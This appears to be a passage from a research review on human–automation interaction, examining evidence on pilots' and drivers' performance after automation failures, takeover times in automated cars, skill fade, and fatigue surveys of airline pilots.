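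In six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch's team concluded that people should stay involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. This principle is plausible but thinly supported, because the published results show that only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from members of Onnasch's team.

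$\tau$ also measures only how consistently performance worsens as automation increases, not by how much, so a small loss at every step produces the same −1 as a large one. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces, where the system's behaviour emerges from interactions that simple tasks leave out. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. The results of the few that used experts did not look different, but so few studies were unlikely to reveal a difference.

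### The first failure

People often respond worse to the first failure of an automated system than to later ones, a pattern called the first-failure effect. After a long period without a failure, they have little reason to expect one and may not know what it looks like. Once they have experienced one, they tend to monitor the system more closely.

The effect makes averages from experiments misleading. If people missed 80% of first failures and 30% of later ones, they would miss about 33% on average in an experiment with 20 failures. But an airline pilot who meets that failure only once in a career would have an 80% chance of missing it.

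In Skitka's first experiment, the aid made 12 mistakes in 67 minutes, or one every five or six minutes. No airline would use an aid that failed so often, and experiments with frequent failures probably understate how often people miss rare ones. Other features of these studies may exaggerate the problem, because students with ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake differ greatly from captains responsible for passengers.

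Some pilots in Riley's experiment kept using the automation throughout its failure, so one failure does not always make people more careful. Frequent false alarms can instead lead people to rely on automation too little. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a flight-control task while an alert helped them watch for conflicting traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with the alerts less and did better at the control task. They had shifted their attention away from the aid, which is sensible except when an alert is real.

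Simulated failures in training let pilots experience their first automation failure safely. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training, so its results describe people who were unprepared for the automation to fail.

### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise automation would lose the skills they need to take over from it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. A second pilot sat beside each of them and carried out routine requests, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

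The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. In some runs they flew without the autopilot but with the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. In others they had neither and used only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised this way, yet the group rarely strayed off course. They controlled speed less accurately. On the arrival, they missed 15% to 23% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots when flying by hand, compared with 8% with the autopilot on.

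The pilots' navigation was worse. The experimenters took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons on the ground, which required them to work out their position and set up the equipment for each new leg. All had learned to do this, but none had practised it recently. They could still operate the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight. Four pilots never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the approach. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without an error.

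The third test covered instrument failures. The experimenters secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify a faulty instrument.

| Failure | Pilots who remarked on it | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

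The pilots rarely had trouble noticing that something was wrong, but they had more trouble working out what it was and what to do next. The airspeed failure, the same kind that began the Air France 447 accident, was the hardest because every airspeed display in the cockpit was wrong. Half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

The study shows which skills were weak, but it cannot prove that automation weakened them, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers flying without automation. Navigating by radio beacon and diagnosing a false airspeed may simply be harder than holding a heading. Part of the evidence for skill loss comes from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and then kept them from flying for four months.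 The pilots kept their control skills but got worse at remembering procedures and tracking a flight's progress, which matches the pattern Casner and colleagues found.

Sixteen is a small sample. Hansman, an outside expert quoted by Inside Science, considered it reasonable because realistic simulator studies are so expensive.

The results suggest that an airline worried about manual flying should do more than tell pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally. Casner and colleagues recommend some practice without the flight director, because following its commands gives pilots little practice in interpreting the instruments on their own. They put more emphasis on frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, which pilots could do in flight, in training sessions or on cheaper computer-based simulators. But pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings did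 no better than the others, perhaps because they had rehearsed a few familiar failures rather than learned a general method for investigating new ones.

### What pilots think about

In principle, supervising the flight management computer could keep navigation skills fresh. A pilot who works out each descent and checks each turn against the chart is still practising while the computer steers. Whether this happens depends on what pilots do with the attention that automation frees.

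In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had eighteen 747-400 pilots fly a simulated arrival into New York. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked each pilot to classify their current thought as being about the immediate task, the flight more generally (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated (such as dinner).

When the automation managed the descent as well as the route, 56% of pilots' thoughts were about the wider flight and 27% about the immediate task, compared with 29% and 50% when pilots planned the descent themselves. Designers hope automation will produce this shift. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common in both cases, at 18% and 21%. They depended much more on whether the pilot was busy, making up 25% of thoughts when pilots were not using the automation's controls and 2% when they were.

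The pilots chose how much automation to use, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the less automated descents, so the comparison is rough. The effect of automation was clearer in the study of flying skills, where the experimenters assigned the conditions. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew without either. Pilots' minds probably wander more often than this in real cruise flight, which lasts for hours without anyone asking them what they are thinking about.

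In *Thoughts in Flight*, pilots' minds wandered more often when they were meeting their altitude and speed targets than when they were missing them, so mind wandering may be harmless, or even sensible, when a flight is going well. But in the skills study, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors once they no longer had the computer, with a correlation of 0.56. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause is also unclear. Years of daydreaming may have eroded these pilots' skills, or they may have been less interested in navigation all along.

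In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) studied a practical monitoring task and found that diligence, distraction and daydreaming all led to failures. They concluded that people may be inherently bad at watching computers work, and that better selection or training is unlikely to change this, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*. If so, training can still help pilots recover from failures they have noticed, but the design of the job has to change for them to notice more failures.

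### Adaptive automation

One way to change the job is to vary how much of it the automation does. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of automation. Static automation does a fixed share of the work whenever it is on, like an ordinary autopilot. With adaptable automation, the pilot adjusts that share. Adaptive automation adjusts it automatically, using information about the flight or signs of the pilot's state, such as eye movements or heart or brain activity. It takes on more work when the pilot is overloaded and gives work back when the pilot has too little to do.

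The idea was already current when Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues studied such shifts in the early 1990s, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. They presented it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. The 1993 reliability experiment gives some reason to think it could work. Handing a task back to pilots from time to time might break up the same monotony without the danger of deliberately making an autopilot less reliable every ten minutes.

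Adaptive automation also creates new risks. Vogl and colleagues stress that pilots must always know which tasks they and the automation are each handling, and why control is shifting. A system that takes over or gives up a task without making this clear would add to the mode confusion that already exists in cockpits. They recommend ample warning before the automation gives up a task, and displays that show the reasons for its decisions. Having pilots adjust the automation manually avoids unexpected changes, but gives them another task when they have the least time for it.

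The sensors would also have to be very accurate, because overload is rare and most alarms for rare dangers are false. If a pilot is overloaded for 5% of a flight, and the system recognises 90% of those minutes but wrongly detects overload in 10% of the rest, about two-thirds of its interventions will be unnecessary. Designers could reduce these by making the system wait for a longer or stronger signal, but it would then react late to a real emergency.

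Tiredness complicates the basic rule of returning tasks to the pilot when workload is low. Having something to do may help a pilot with passive fatigue but not one who needs sleep, and a system that measured only workload could not distinguish between the two.

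## Driving simulator and test track experiments on taking back control

A pilot who finds a fault during the cruise sometimes has several minutes to diagnose it. A driver usually has seconds, as the psychologist Ben Morrison points out in Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*, and nobody requires drivers to train with a new system before they use it. Much of the research on cars has therefore focused on how quickly people can take back control and how much warning they need.

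### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads. Its sensors detect a crash blocking the lane, and it sounds a takeover request. The driver has to notice the request, look at the road and work out what is happening. They then have to choose between braking and changing lanes, get their hands and feet to the controls, carry out the manoeuvre and steady the car. In a Level 2 car there may be no request, so the driver may also have to discover the problem.

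The order of these steps varies. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, studied 30 people on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself, although a person in the back seat was steering with hidden controls. After 72% of takeover requests, people looked first at the instrument display, where the request appeared, rather than at the road.

Takeover time usually means the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers define that input as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Others measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the car would hit the obstacle or reach the limit of what its system can handle.

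How quickly a driver first touches the controls is a poor measure of a safe takeover, because the touch comes before most of the manoeuvre and sometimes before the driver has understood the scene. A driver who quickly grabs the wheel and swerves into an occupied lane would score well. In Pipkorn's experiment, 5% of participants switched off the automation without having looked at the road ahead. For up to 15 seconds after a takeover request, participants also looked at the road less than they did in manual driving, although all of them had taken over within ten seconds.

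### Takeover times and time budgets

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments, which reported 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so they may take over slowly because they are being careful.

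The team also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
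| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

(* Based on five or fewer experiments.)

Holding a phone slowed people in taking back control far more than looking at a mounted screen did, probably because they had to put the phone down and move their arms. Age made no consistent difference.

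The average of 2.72 seconds probably understates how long an unprepared driver needs. In 92 of the 129 experiments, researchers tested the same people under several conditions, and people took back control one second faster on their second try. This resembles the first-failure effect in pilots. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot establish a safe time budget.

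In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) systematically reviewed 100 articles to examine how much time drivers need to take back control. Experiments commonly use a time budget of 7 seconds, but the researchers who ran them recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Across the experiments that reported the necessary figures, the recommended budget exceeded the typical takeover time by an average of 6 seconds. The reviewers call this extra time the takeover buffer.

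The six-second figure partly reflects what the experimenters chose to test. In eight of the 11 experiments the reviewers compare, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. An experiment that compares only four and seven seconds can show that seven is better, but not that it is enough. The reviewers also propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that outcomes improve with a longer budget up to a point and then gradually worsen, because a driver who sees no hazard may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. They would rather have the car predict how long a particular driver will need and add a buffer, but the car would then have to assess the driver's state accurately before each request.

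At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres every second. If it keeps that speed $v$ for a takeover time $t$ and the driver then brakes at a rate $a$, the distance it needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Hard braking on a dry road is about 7 metres per second squared, which makes the second term about 70 metres.

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver's first input | Distance to a standstill |
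|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (average) | 85 m | 155 m |
| 5 s | 156 m | 226 m |
| 10 s (slow) | 313 m | 383 m |

At this speed, a car travels 219 metres in a seven-second time budget. An average driver could stop with more than 60 metres to spare. A driver who took five seconds to respond would hit the obstacle at about 23 mph, and one who took ten would reach it at full speed before touching the controls. To stop in time, a driver would have to start braking hard within about 4.8 seconds.

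Many drivers would manage this, but not all. The review includes an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took an average of 3.66 seconds to take back control (standard deviation 1.24 seconds). If their times were normally distributed, nearly one in five would have needed more than 4.8 seconds. This is not a crash rate, because some of those drivers could still steer round the obstacle and some cars start slowing when they issue the request. But an average alone is a poor guide to whether a budget is long enough.

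Nearly all of these times come from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 real takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The drivers and situations also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Simulators are more reliable for showing that a handheld device slows people down than for showing how many seconds they need to take back control.

### Speed and quality

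A driver can respond quickly and still drive badly afterwards, so some researchers now measure response speed and driving quality separately. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 people take over nine times each in a simulator. Each request came seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision blocking the lane. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that participants did while the car was driving.

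Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how capable the driver feels of handling the situation minus how demanding it seems. If this is right, an alert driver may react at once and still struggle with a manoeuvre that is too hard for them. However, the team measured spare capacity partly through questionnaires after each takeover, so people who had just done well may have rated themselves as more capable. Each automated drive also lasted only 30 to 60 seconds before the takeover request, so participants knew one would come within a minute.

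The hazard may matter more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) combined two simulated hazards, a moving pedestrian and a crash blocking the road, with three conditions: no extra task, a conversation and a memory task. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to the crash. Their manoeuvres around the pedestrian took longer and varied more, presumably because they had to predict where the pedestrian would go. The extra tasks affected how people controlled the car less than the type of hazard did. Measuring only the driver's state would therefore be a poor way to judge whether they are ready to take over. However, both tasks occupied the mind rather than the hands, and holding a phone might have had a larger effect.

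### Drivers who see the obstacle and still hit it

Drivers using partial automation have to watch the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether watching is enough to prevent a crash. In two of its test track experiments, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The participants' car did not react, and 21 of the 76 participants (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

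The researchers had tried to prevent this. They told participants beforehand that the system had limits and that they were responsible for supervising it, and 60 of the 76 had classroom training. Anyone who looked away too long or too often received a reminder, and the reminders did keep people's eyes on the road.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used recordings of the same 76 drives to study when drivers reacted. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the leading vehicle and reappeared about three seconds before impact. Almost half of the drivers who crashed never steered, and the rest steered too late. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Those drivers began steering no earlier, and nine of the 30 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without the requirement.

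All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. The typical high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. At the test's top speed of 70 km/h, those times correspond to about 21 and 37 metres from the object.

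Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on drivers' expectations. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle appears to grow, and a person driving manually brakes or steers when it grows faster than they expected. Someone who expects the car to brake will tolerate more of this growth before acting. By the time they realise the car will not respond, it may be too late to avoid the obstacle.

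The interviews are weaker evidence than the crashes. People who have just hit something have an obvious reason to say they thought the car would stop, and the crash may have affected how they rated their earlier trust. Inattention also played some part, because 70% of those who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road during the previous half hour. High trust could explain why drivers both watched the road less and waited for the car to act. But a camera checking their gaze in the last few seconds before the crash would have detected nothing wrong. Drivers need to understand that the car will not act, as well as watch the road.

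A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does and when it will do it. The participants had heard about the system's limits, but half an hour of nearly perfect driving seems to have given many of them a different mental model. This directly demonstrates the problem with specificity of trust that Lee and See described.

In a later experiment in Pipkorn's thesis, nobody hit the object in the same situation. Some participants spent 30 minutes in a car that drove itself and then issued a takeover request, either 18 or 9 seconds before it would have reached the object. Others used adaptive cruise control and steered the car themselves. An explicit request and continuous steering may both make it clear who has to act. Comparison with the earlier crashes is limited because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, and the request changed both what drivers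 knew and when they knew it.

The test track reproduced the physical experience of driving but not the danger. The stationary car was a balloon, there was no other traffic, and a safety driver sat in the back. Some participants may have waited because they assumed nobody would let them get hurt. All of them were Volvo employees driving a Volvo, which could also have raised their trust in the car. Using a garbage bag as an obstacle matters less than it might seem, since drivers hit the bag and the balloon car about equally often (13 of 46 and 8 of 30).

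Automation can also look safer in more realistic experiments. In another test track experiment, 17 of Pipkorn's participants took over before a simulated roadworks zone and drove through it almost as well as they had in manual driving. Earlier simulator studies had found much harsher manoeuvres after automation, partly because in many of them the takeover request came just as the hazard appeared. Drivers had to get ready and respond at the same time, while the manual drivers they were compared with already had their hands on the wheel.

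Level 2 drivers often get no request to take back control, and simulator experiments continue to find that they perform worse in these situations. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with the automation on and came closer to a collision. Most people driving manually acted before a hazard had fully developed. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) made the automated steering fail without warning and found that response times depended on how severe the failure was and how much else the driver had to think about. Their statistical model predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

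Drivers may not notice that they have become less ready to take over. In the Macquarie University experiment, people drove about six kilometres in a simulator and rated their situation awareness higher when the car was automated. Yet they travelled farther before reacting to hazards, including ones they could have anticipated, such as another vehicle with its indicator on. George Nasser, who led the study, considers it unrealistic to expect car buyers to take a course and recommends displays that continuously show what the system is doing and its limits. The Volvo results give some reason for caution, because clear information before the drive did not prevent crashes, although information given when drivers need it might work better.

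### Sleepiness under automation

Half an hour or less of automated driving is enough to study expectations but may be too short to study fatigue. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, people in monotonous automated drives began to do worse on a signal-detection task after about 40 minutes. Their brain activity changed at around the same time. The vigilance decrement usually comes earlier, so this later drop may reflect growing drowsiness instead.

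People also feel sleepier after supervising a car than after driving it. The three small studies in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared the same people's ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale after each kind of drive.

| Study | Participants | After manual driving | After supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 5.35 | 6.88 |
| 2 | 19 | 5.45 | 6.63 |
| 3 | 19 | 4.74 | 5.89 |

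The differences of 1 to 1.5 points are moderate, and each was only just statistically significant, but finding a similar gap three times makes chance a less likely explanation. In the first two studies, the average after supervising was close to 7, which counts as sleepy.

The word "latent" in the title implies that the drivers were already sleepy and that driving had hidden it. Passive fatigue could also explain the sleepiness, and ratings taken after the drive are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

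Listening to music did not remove the difference between supervising and driving. A more absorbing secondary task might help if the cause is passive fatigue, but it would compete with the road for attention. Using a handheld device adds more than a second to the average takeover time, while Zhang and colleagues found no significant delay from tasks that involved only listening or thinking. A conversation may therefore be a reasonable compromise for a bored Level 3 driver. But at Level 2, even a task that doesn't affect takeover time could make the driver miss a hazard.

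Another approach is to try to improve the warning without giving the driver anything else to do. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had people monitor a simulated Level 3 car for 20 monotonous minutes before asking them to take over. Some heard only a beep. For others, an experimenter also released peppermint scent, either with the beep or three seconds before it.

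People reported noticing the scent in 8 of 13 takeovers when the experimenter released it with the beep, but in only 2 of 8 when it came earlier. Chance could easily produce this difference. Technical problems left 33 usable takeovers, from 18 people, out of the 54 planned. Each kind of reminder also had its own driving scenarios, so the effects of reminder and scenario cannot be separated. Measures of safety, vehicle control and the drivers' own experience gave inconsistent results. Wang and colleagues treat the results as hypotheses. Their experiment is mainly useful for showing that a "three-second" scent warning may not give three seconds' notice, because the scent takes time to reach the driver, who then has to recognise it.

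Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their analysis, because too few experiments had recorded them. Their collection of takeover times is the largest, but it cannot be used to estimate how much longer tired drivers need to take back control.

### Taking over after sleep

Drivers will sometimes fall asleep in a Level 3 car that allows them to look away for an hour. In the few experiments that Zhang and colleagues found on resting with closed eyes, it added 1.19 seconds to the average takeover time. This is probably a poor estimate of the delay caused by sleep, because a person resting with closed eyes can remain ready for an alarm.

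*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* studied actual sleep in a simulator by recording participants' brain activity and eye movements. Researchers asked participants either to sleep or to stay awake during automated drives of 5 to 60 minutes, then interrupted the drive with a takeover request. Participants then rated their sleepiness and continued driving manually. This later driving is important to study because an alarm can wake someone and get them to grab the wheel while sleep inertia still affects their judgement. However, participants had practised a takeover before each session and knew that another was coming.

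Sleep inertia lasts for minutes, and a car at 70 mph travels almost 1.9 kilometres a minute. A car that allowed its driver to sleep would therefore need to warn them several kilometres ahead. That may be possible for a motorway exit on its map, but not for a crash that has just happened round the next bend. In an emergency, the car would have to stop safely without the driver, as a Level 4 car does.

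## Surveys and sleep studies of working pilots and drivers

Researchers survey pilots and drivers, or record when they sleep during their normal schedules, to find out how often they are tired at work. Experiments can show how tiredness affects people, but not how often it occurs on the job.

### The European pilot surveys

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' associations, ran an online survey from 4 August to 7 September 2026. The aviation consultancy Baines Simmons analysed about 7,200 voluntary responses from 32 countries. EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026) gives these results:

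| What pilots reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Microsleep, nodding or difficulty staying alert at least once in the past four weeks | 76.8% |
| Flying while too fatigued to work at least once in the past three months | 52% |
| Usually or always having too little time off between duties | 38.8% |
| Using commander's discretion to extend a duty in the past four weeks | 38.3% |
| At least slight concern about the consequences of refusing an extension | 69.1% |
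| Trusting their airline's fatigue reporting system | 11.9% |

(Commander's discretion lets a captain extend a duty beyond the legal maximum in exceptional circumstances.)

The survey also asked pilots what they usually did when fatigue made them unfit for duty. While 37.2% said they reported themselves unfit because of fatigue and 16.8% reported sick, 24.2% said they flew without reporting it.

Many news outlets misreported the 76.8%. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, gave it as the share of pilots who had experienced a microsleep, and The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) described "involuntary episodes of sleep". But as Leff (2026) points out in *Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit*, the question also counted pilots who had experienced "head nodding,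 or fought to keep your eyes open". The combined answers can't show how many pilots slept. Fighting to stay awake in a cockpit is still alarming, but a pilot who is awake can ask a colleague to take over.

The 2023 survey had almost the same main result. According to TravelDailyNews, 75% of nearly 6,900 pilots from 31 countries reported at least one microsleep in the previous four weeks. *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (European Transport Safety Council, 2023) also reports that 12% trusted their airline's reporting system and 11% thought their fatigue reports had led to safety improvements. According to Boese's *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines* (2026), the ECA concludes that the problems have persisted almost unchanged. That may be right, but the 2023 survey came before the summer peak and the 2026 survey during it. If pilots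 are usually more tired in August, similar figures could hide a modest improvement.

The larger uncertainty comes from who chose to answer. Tired pilots have more reason to answer a fatigue survey, and Leff notes that the ECA's members would benefit from stricter work rules. With 7,000 responses, random error would be only about one percentage point, but a large sample doesn't correct for self-selection.

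The 2026 survey alone can establish little about European pilots as a whole. LSE's *Half of airline pilots report fatigue which could jeopardise passenger safety* describes an earlier survey whose 7,239 participants made up about 14% of Europe's commercial pilots. If the 2026 survey reached a similar share, the true proportion of pilots with any of the symptoms would be about 11% if no pilot outside the survey had them, and about 97% if every one did. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range would require assumptions about the pilots who didn't take part.

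The survey does show that the problem affects more than a few pilots. About 5,500 pilots reported at least one of the symptoms within four weeks, and about 1,700 said they usually flew without reporting it when they were unfit. Regulators have reason to investigate even if these pilots are unrepresentative.

Comparisons within the survey may be more useful than the overall percentages. Leff reports that 34.1% of pilots at low-cost airlines had five or more of the combined episodes in four weeks, compared with 30.7% at charter airlines and 19.6% at network airlines. *Fatigue des pilotes européens, l'alerte des cockpits* (Brémont, 2026) reports that about two in five pilots at airlines based in Spain usually flew despite excessive fatigue, compared with a third in France and one in ten in the United Kingdom. These gaps could be misleading if tired pilots were more likely to respond in some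 countries or types of airline than in others. The survey did not measure accidents, so the gaps are not direct evidence about them.

### Sleepiness at the start of descent

Field studies rely less on memory because pilots report how sleepy they are during the flight. *A Large-Scale European Union Study of Aircrew Fatigue During Long Night* (Sallinen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2021; research first published in 2020) followed 265 pilots and 127 cabin crew from 24 airlines for up to 14 days each. Participants kept sleep diaries and wore wrist monitors that recorded movement to estimate sleep. They also rated themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale 15 minutes before the aircraft began its descent, shortly before a busy and critical phase of flight for pilots.

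The researchers counted a rating of 7 or more as high fatigue.

| Type of duty | Duties recorded | High fatigue at the start of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Day (starts at 7:00 or later, ends before 23:00) | 659 | 15% |
| Early start (between 5:00 and 6:59) | 163 | 19% |
| Late finish (between 23:00 and 1:59) | 123 | 31% |
| Night (includes some time between 2:00 and 4:59) | 496 | 34% |
| Night covering the whole period from 2:00 to 5:59* | 177 | 42% |

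(* These duties are also included in the row above.)

A rating of 7 is a warning sign, but it falls short of fighting sleep, so these figures don't show how many crew were nodding off. The follow-up report, *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)* (Sallinen, Åkerstedt et al., 2025), cites driving research in which almost half of participants had a higher risk of crashing or driving erratically within minutes of giving a rating of 7, and nearly all did after a rating of 8 or 9. Nobody has shown that these thresholds apply to flying.

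Leff argues that even the 42% on the worst nights is far below the 76.8% in the union's survey. This comparison is mistaken because the first figure is a share of duties and the second is a share of pilots over four weeks. Suppose a pilot works 12 duties in that time and has a 10% chance of nodding or fighting sleep on each one. If the duties are independent, the chance of at least one episode is

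$$1-(1-0.10)^{12} \approx 0.72$$

So 72% of pilots could report an episode within four weeks even though 90% of duties passed without one. In practice, duties are not independent, because some pilots have much harder schedules than others, but the two studies still don't contradict each other.

Working through the body clock's low point, which the researchers define as 2:00 to 5:59, was the strongest predictor of high fatigue. It roughly tripled the odds of high fatigue (the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it does not). The length of a night duty mattered little. High fatigue occurred on 41% of night duties longer than ten hours and 32% of shorter ones, but the odds were almost identical when the researchers used only one duty per person. That estimate was imprecise and very few night duties were short, so the study does not show that airlines can safely lengthen night duties.

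Duty length matters during the day. Sallinen and colleagues (2025) found high fatigue on 40% of duties that started at a favourable time but lasted more than 13 hours, about the same rate as on duties that spanned the full night.

Among night duties, each additional hour of sleep in the previous 24 hours was associated with about 21% lower odds of high fatigue. If a pilot starts with a 34% chance of high fatigue, two more hours of sleep would correspond to a chance of about 24%. Crews on nights that covered the body clock's whole low point had slept an average of only 3.9 hours in the 24 hours before descent. Better planning can help, but the body clock makes it harder to sleep in the afternoon before a night flight.

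This study also relied on volunteers, and 392 of the 1,634 people who registered took part. The researchers did not invite airlines that used exemptions from the standard duty rules, and the study did not include the most extreme schedules that the rules allow. The percentages may therefore be too low for the airlines where fatigue is worst.

American pilots show a similar pattern. Leff describes a 2026 report by NASA researchers on a field study of 159 pilots at four airlines. On trips that included overnight flying or shifts between early starts and late finishes, pilots slept about half an hour less and did slightly worse on reaction-time tests. They performed worst between about 1 and 4 am in their home time zone.

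### Boredom or lack of sleep?

A pilot's sleepiness rating at the end of a quiet cruise doesn't show whether the cause is lack of sleep or hours of watching the autopilot. Cabin crew are a rough comparison because they work the same nights but don't monitor automation, and they reported high fatigue at the start of descent at least as often as pilots did. Lack of sleep and the body clock can evidently make people very tired at night even when they aren't monitoring automation. But Sallinen and colleagues point out that cabin crew often sit down after a hectic period just as pilots get busier, which may wake the pilots up. The comparison therefore can't rule out that monitoring made pilots sleepier earlier in the flight.

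Surveys on boredom address the effect of automation more directly. In a survey of 273 airline pilots that Hemant Bhana published in 2010, those who bored easily also tended to report more complacency about automation. This fits the theory that having too little to do reduces attention, but a questionnaire records how pilots describe their own behaviour, not how often they check the instruments. Pilots who are frank about being bored may also be franker about complacency. The correlation also does not show that automation caused either tendency.

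### Duty limits and fatigue reports

Regulators limit fatigue mainly by limiting working time. In the European Union, a two-pilot airline crew that starts between 6:00 and 13:29 and makes one or two flights can normally be on flight duty for up to 13 hours. The limit falls to 11 hours for duties that start in the evening or at night. Each flight after the second reduces the limit by half an hour. Airlines can plan some extensions, and captains can use their discretion when something unexpected happens. Other rules set minimum rest periods and limit total hours over weeks and months.

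The United States revised its rules for passenger airlines in January 2014. According to Leff, the new rules raised minimum rest from eight hours to ten, including an uninterrupted eight-hour opportunity to sleep, and raised the recurring period off from 24 hours to 30. They also made duty limits depend more on the body clock, but allowed nine hours of flying instead of eight for crews starting at favourable times. In a survey of 92 pilots a few months later, 35% thought the new rules had reduced their fatigue and 33% thought they had made it worse. A survey of so few volunteers can't establish whether the rules reduced fatigue overall, and Leff knows of no national estimate of the effect.

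Duty limits guarantee time off, but not sleep. A pilot with ten hours between duties still has to travel, eat and wind down, perhaps at a time of day when sleep is difficult. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which commissioned the follow-up research, accepts that limits alone are not enough at night. In its account of the first phase of the research, EASA recommends that airlines use its other main approach, fatigue risk management, for night duties.

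Under fatigue risk management, an airline looks for the duties that tire its crews and changes them. It can start with software that uses the two-process model to predict alertness from each schedule. It then compares the predictions with fatigue reports, sleep diaries or sleepiness ratings. If crews on a particular overnight route keep reporting exhaustion, the airline might move the departure time, add a pilot or schedule more rest beforehand, and then check whether the reports decline.

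This works only if tired pilots report their fatigue. Suppose crews at one airline are too tired to fly 100 times in a month and report 60 of those occasions. Crews at another airline are too tired 200 times but report only 40 because they fear for their jobs. The second airline has twice as much fatigue but a third fewer reports, so its managers may conclude that their schedules are better. Pilots who call in sick when they are exhausted avoid the dangerous flight but hide the cause from schedulers.

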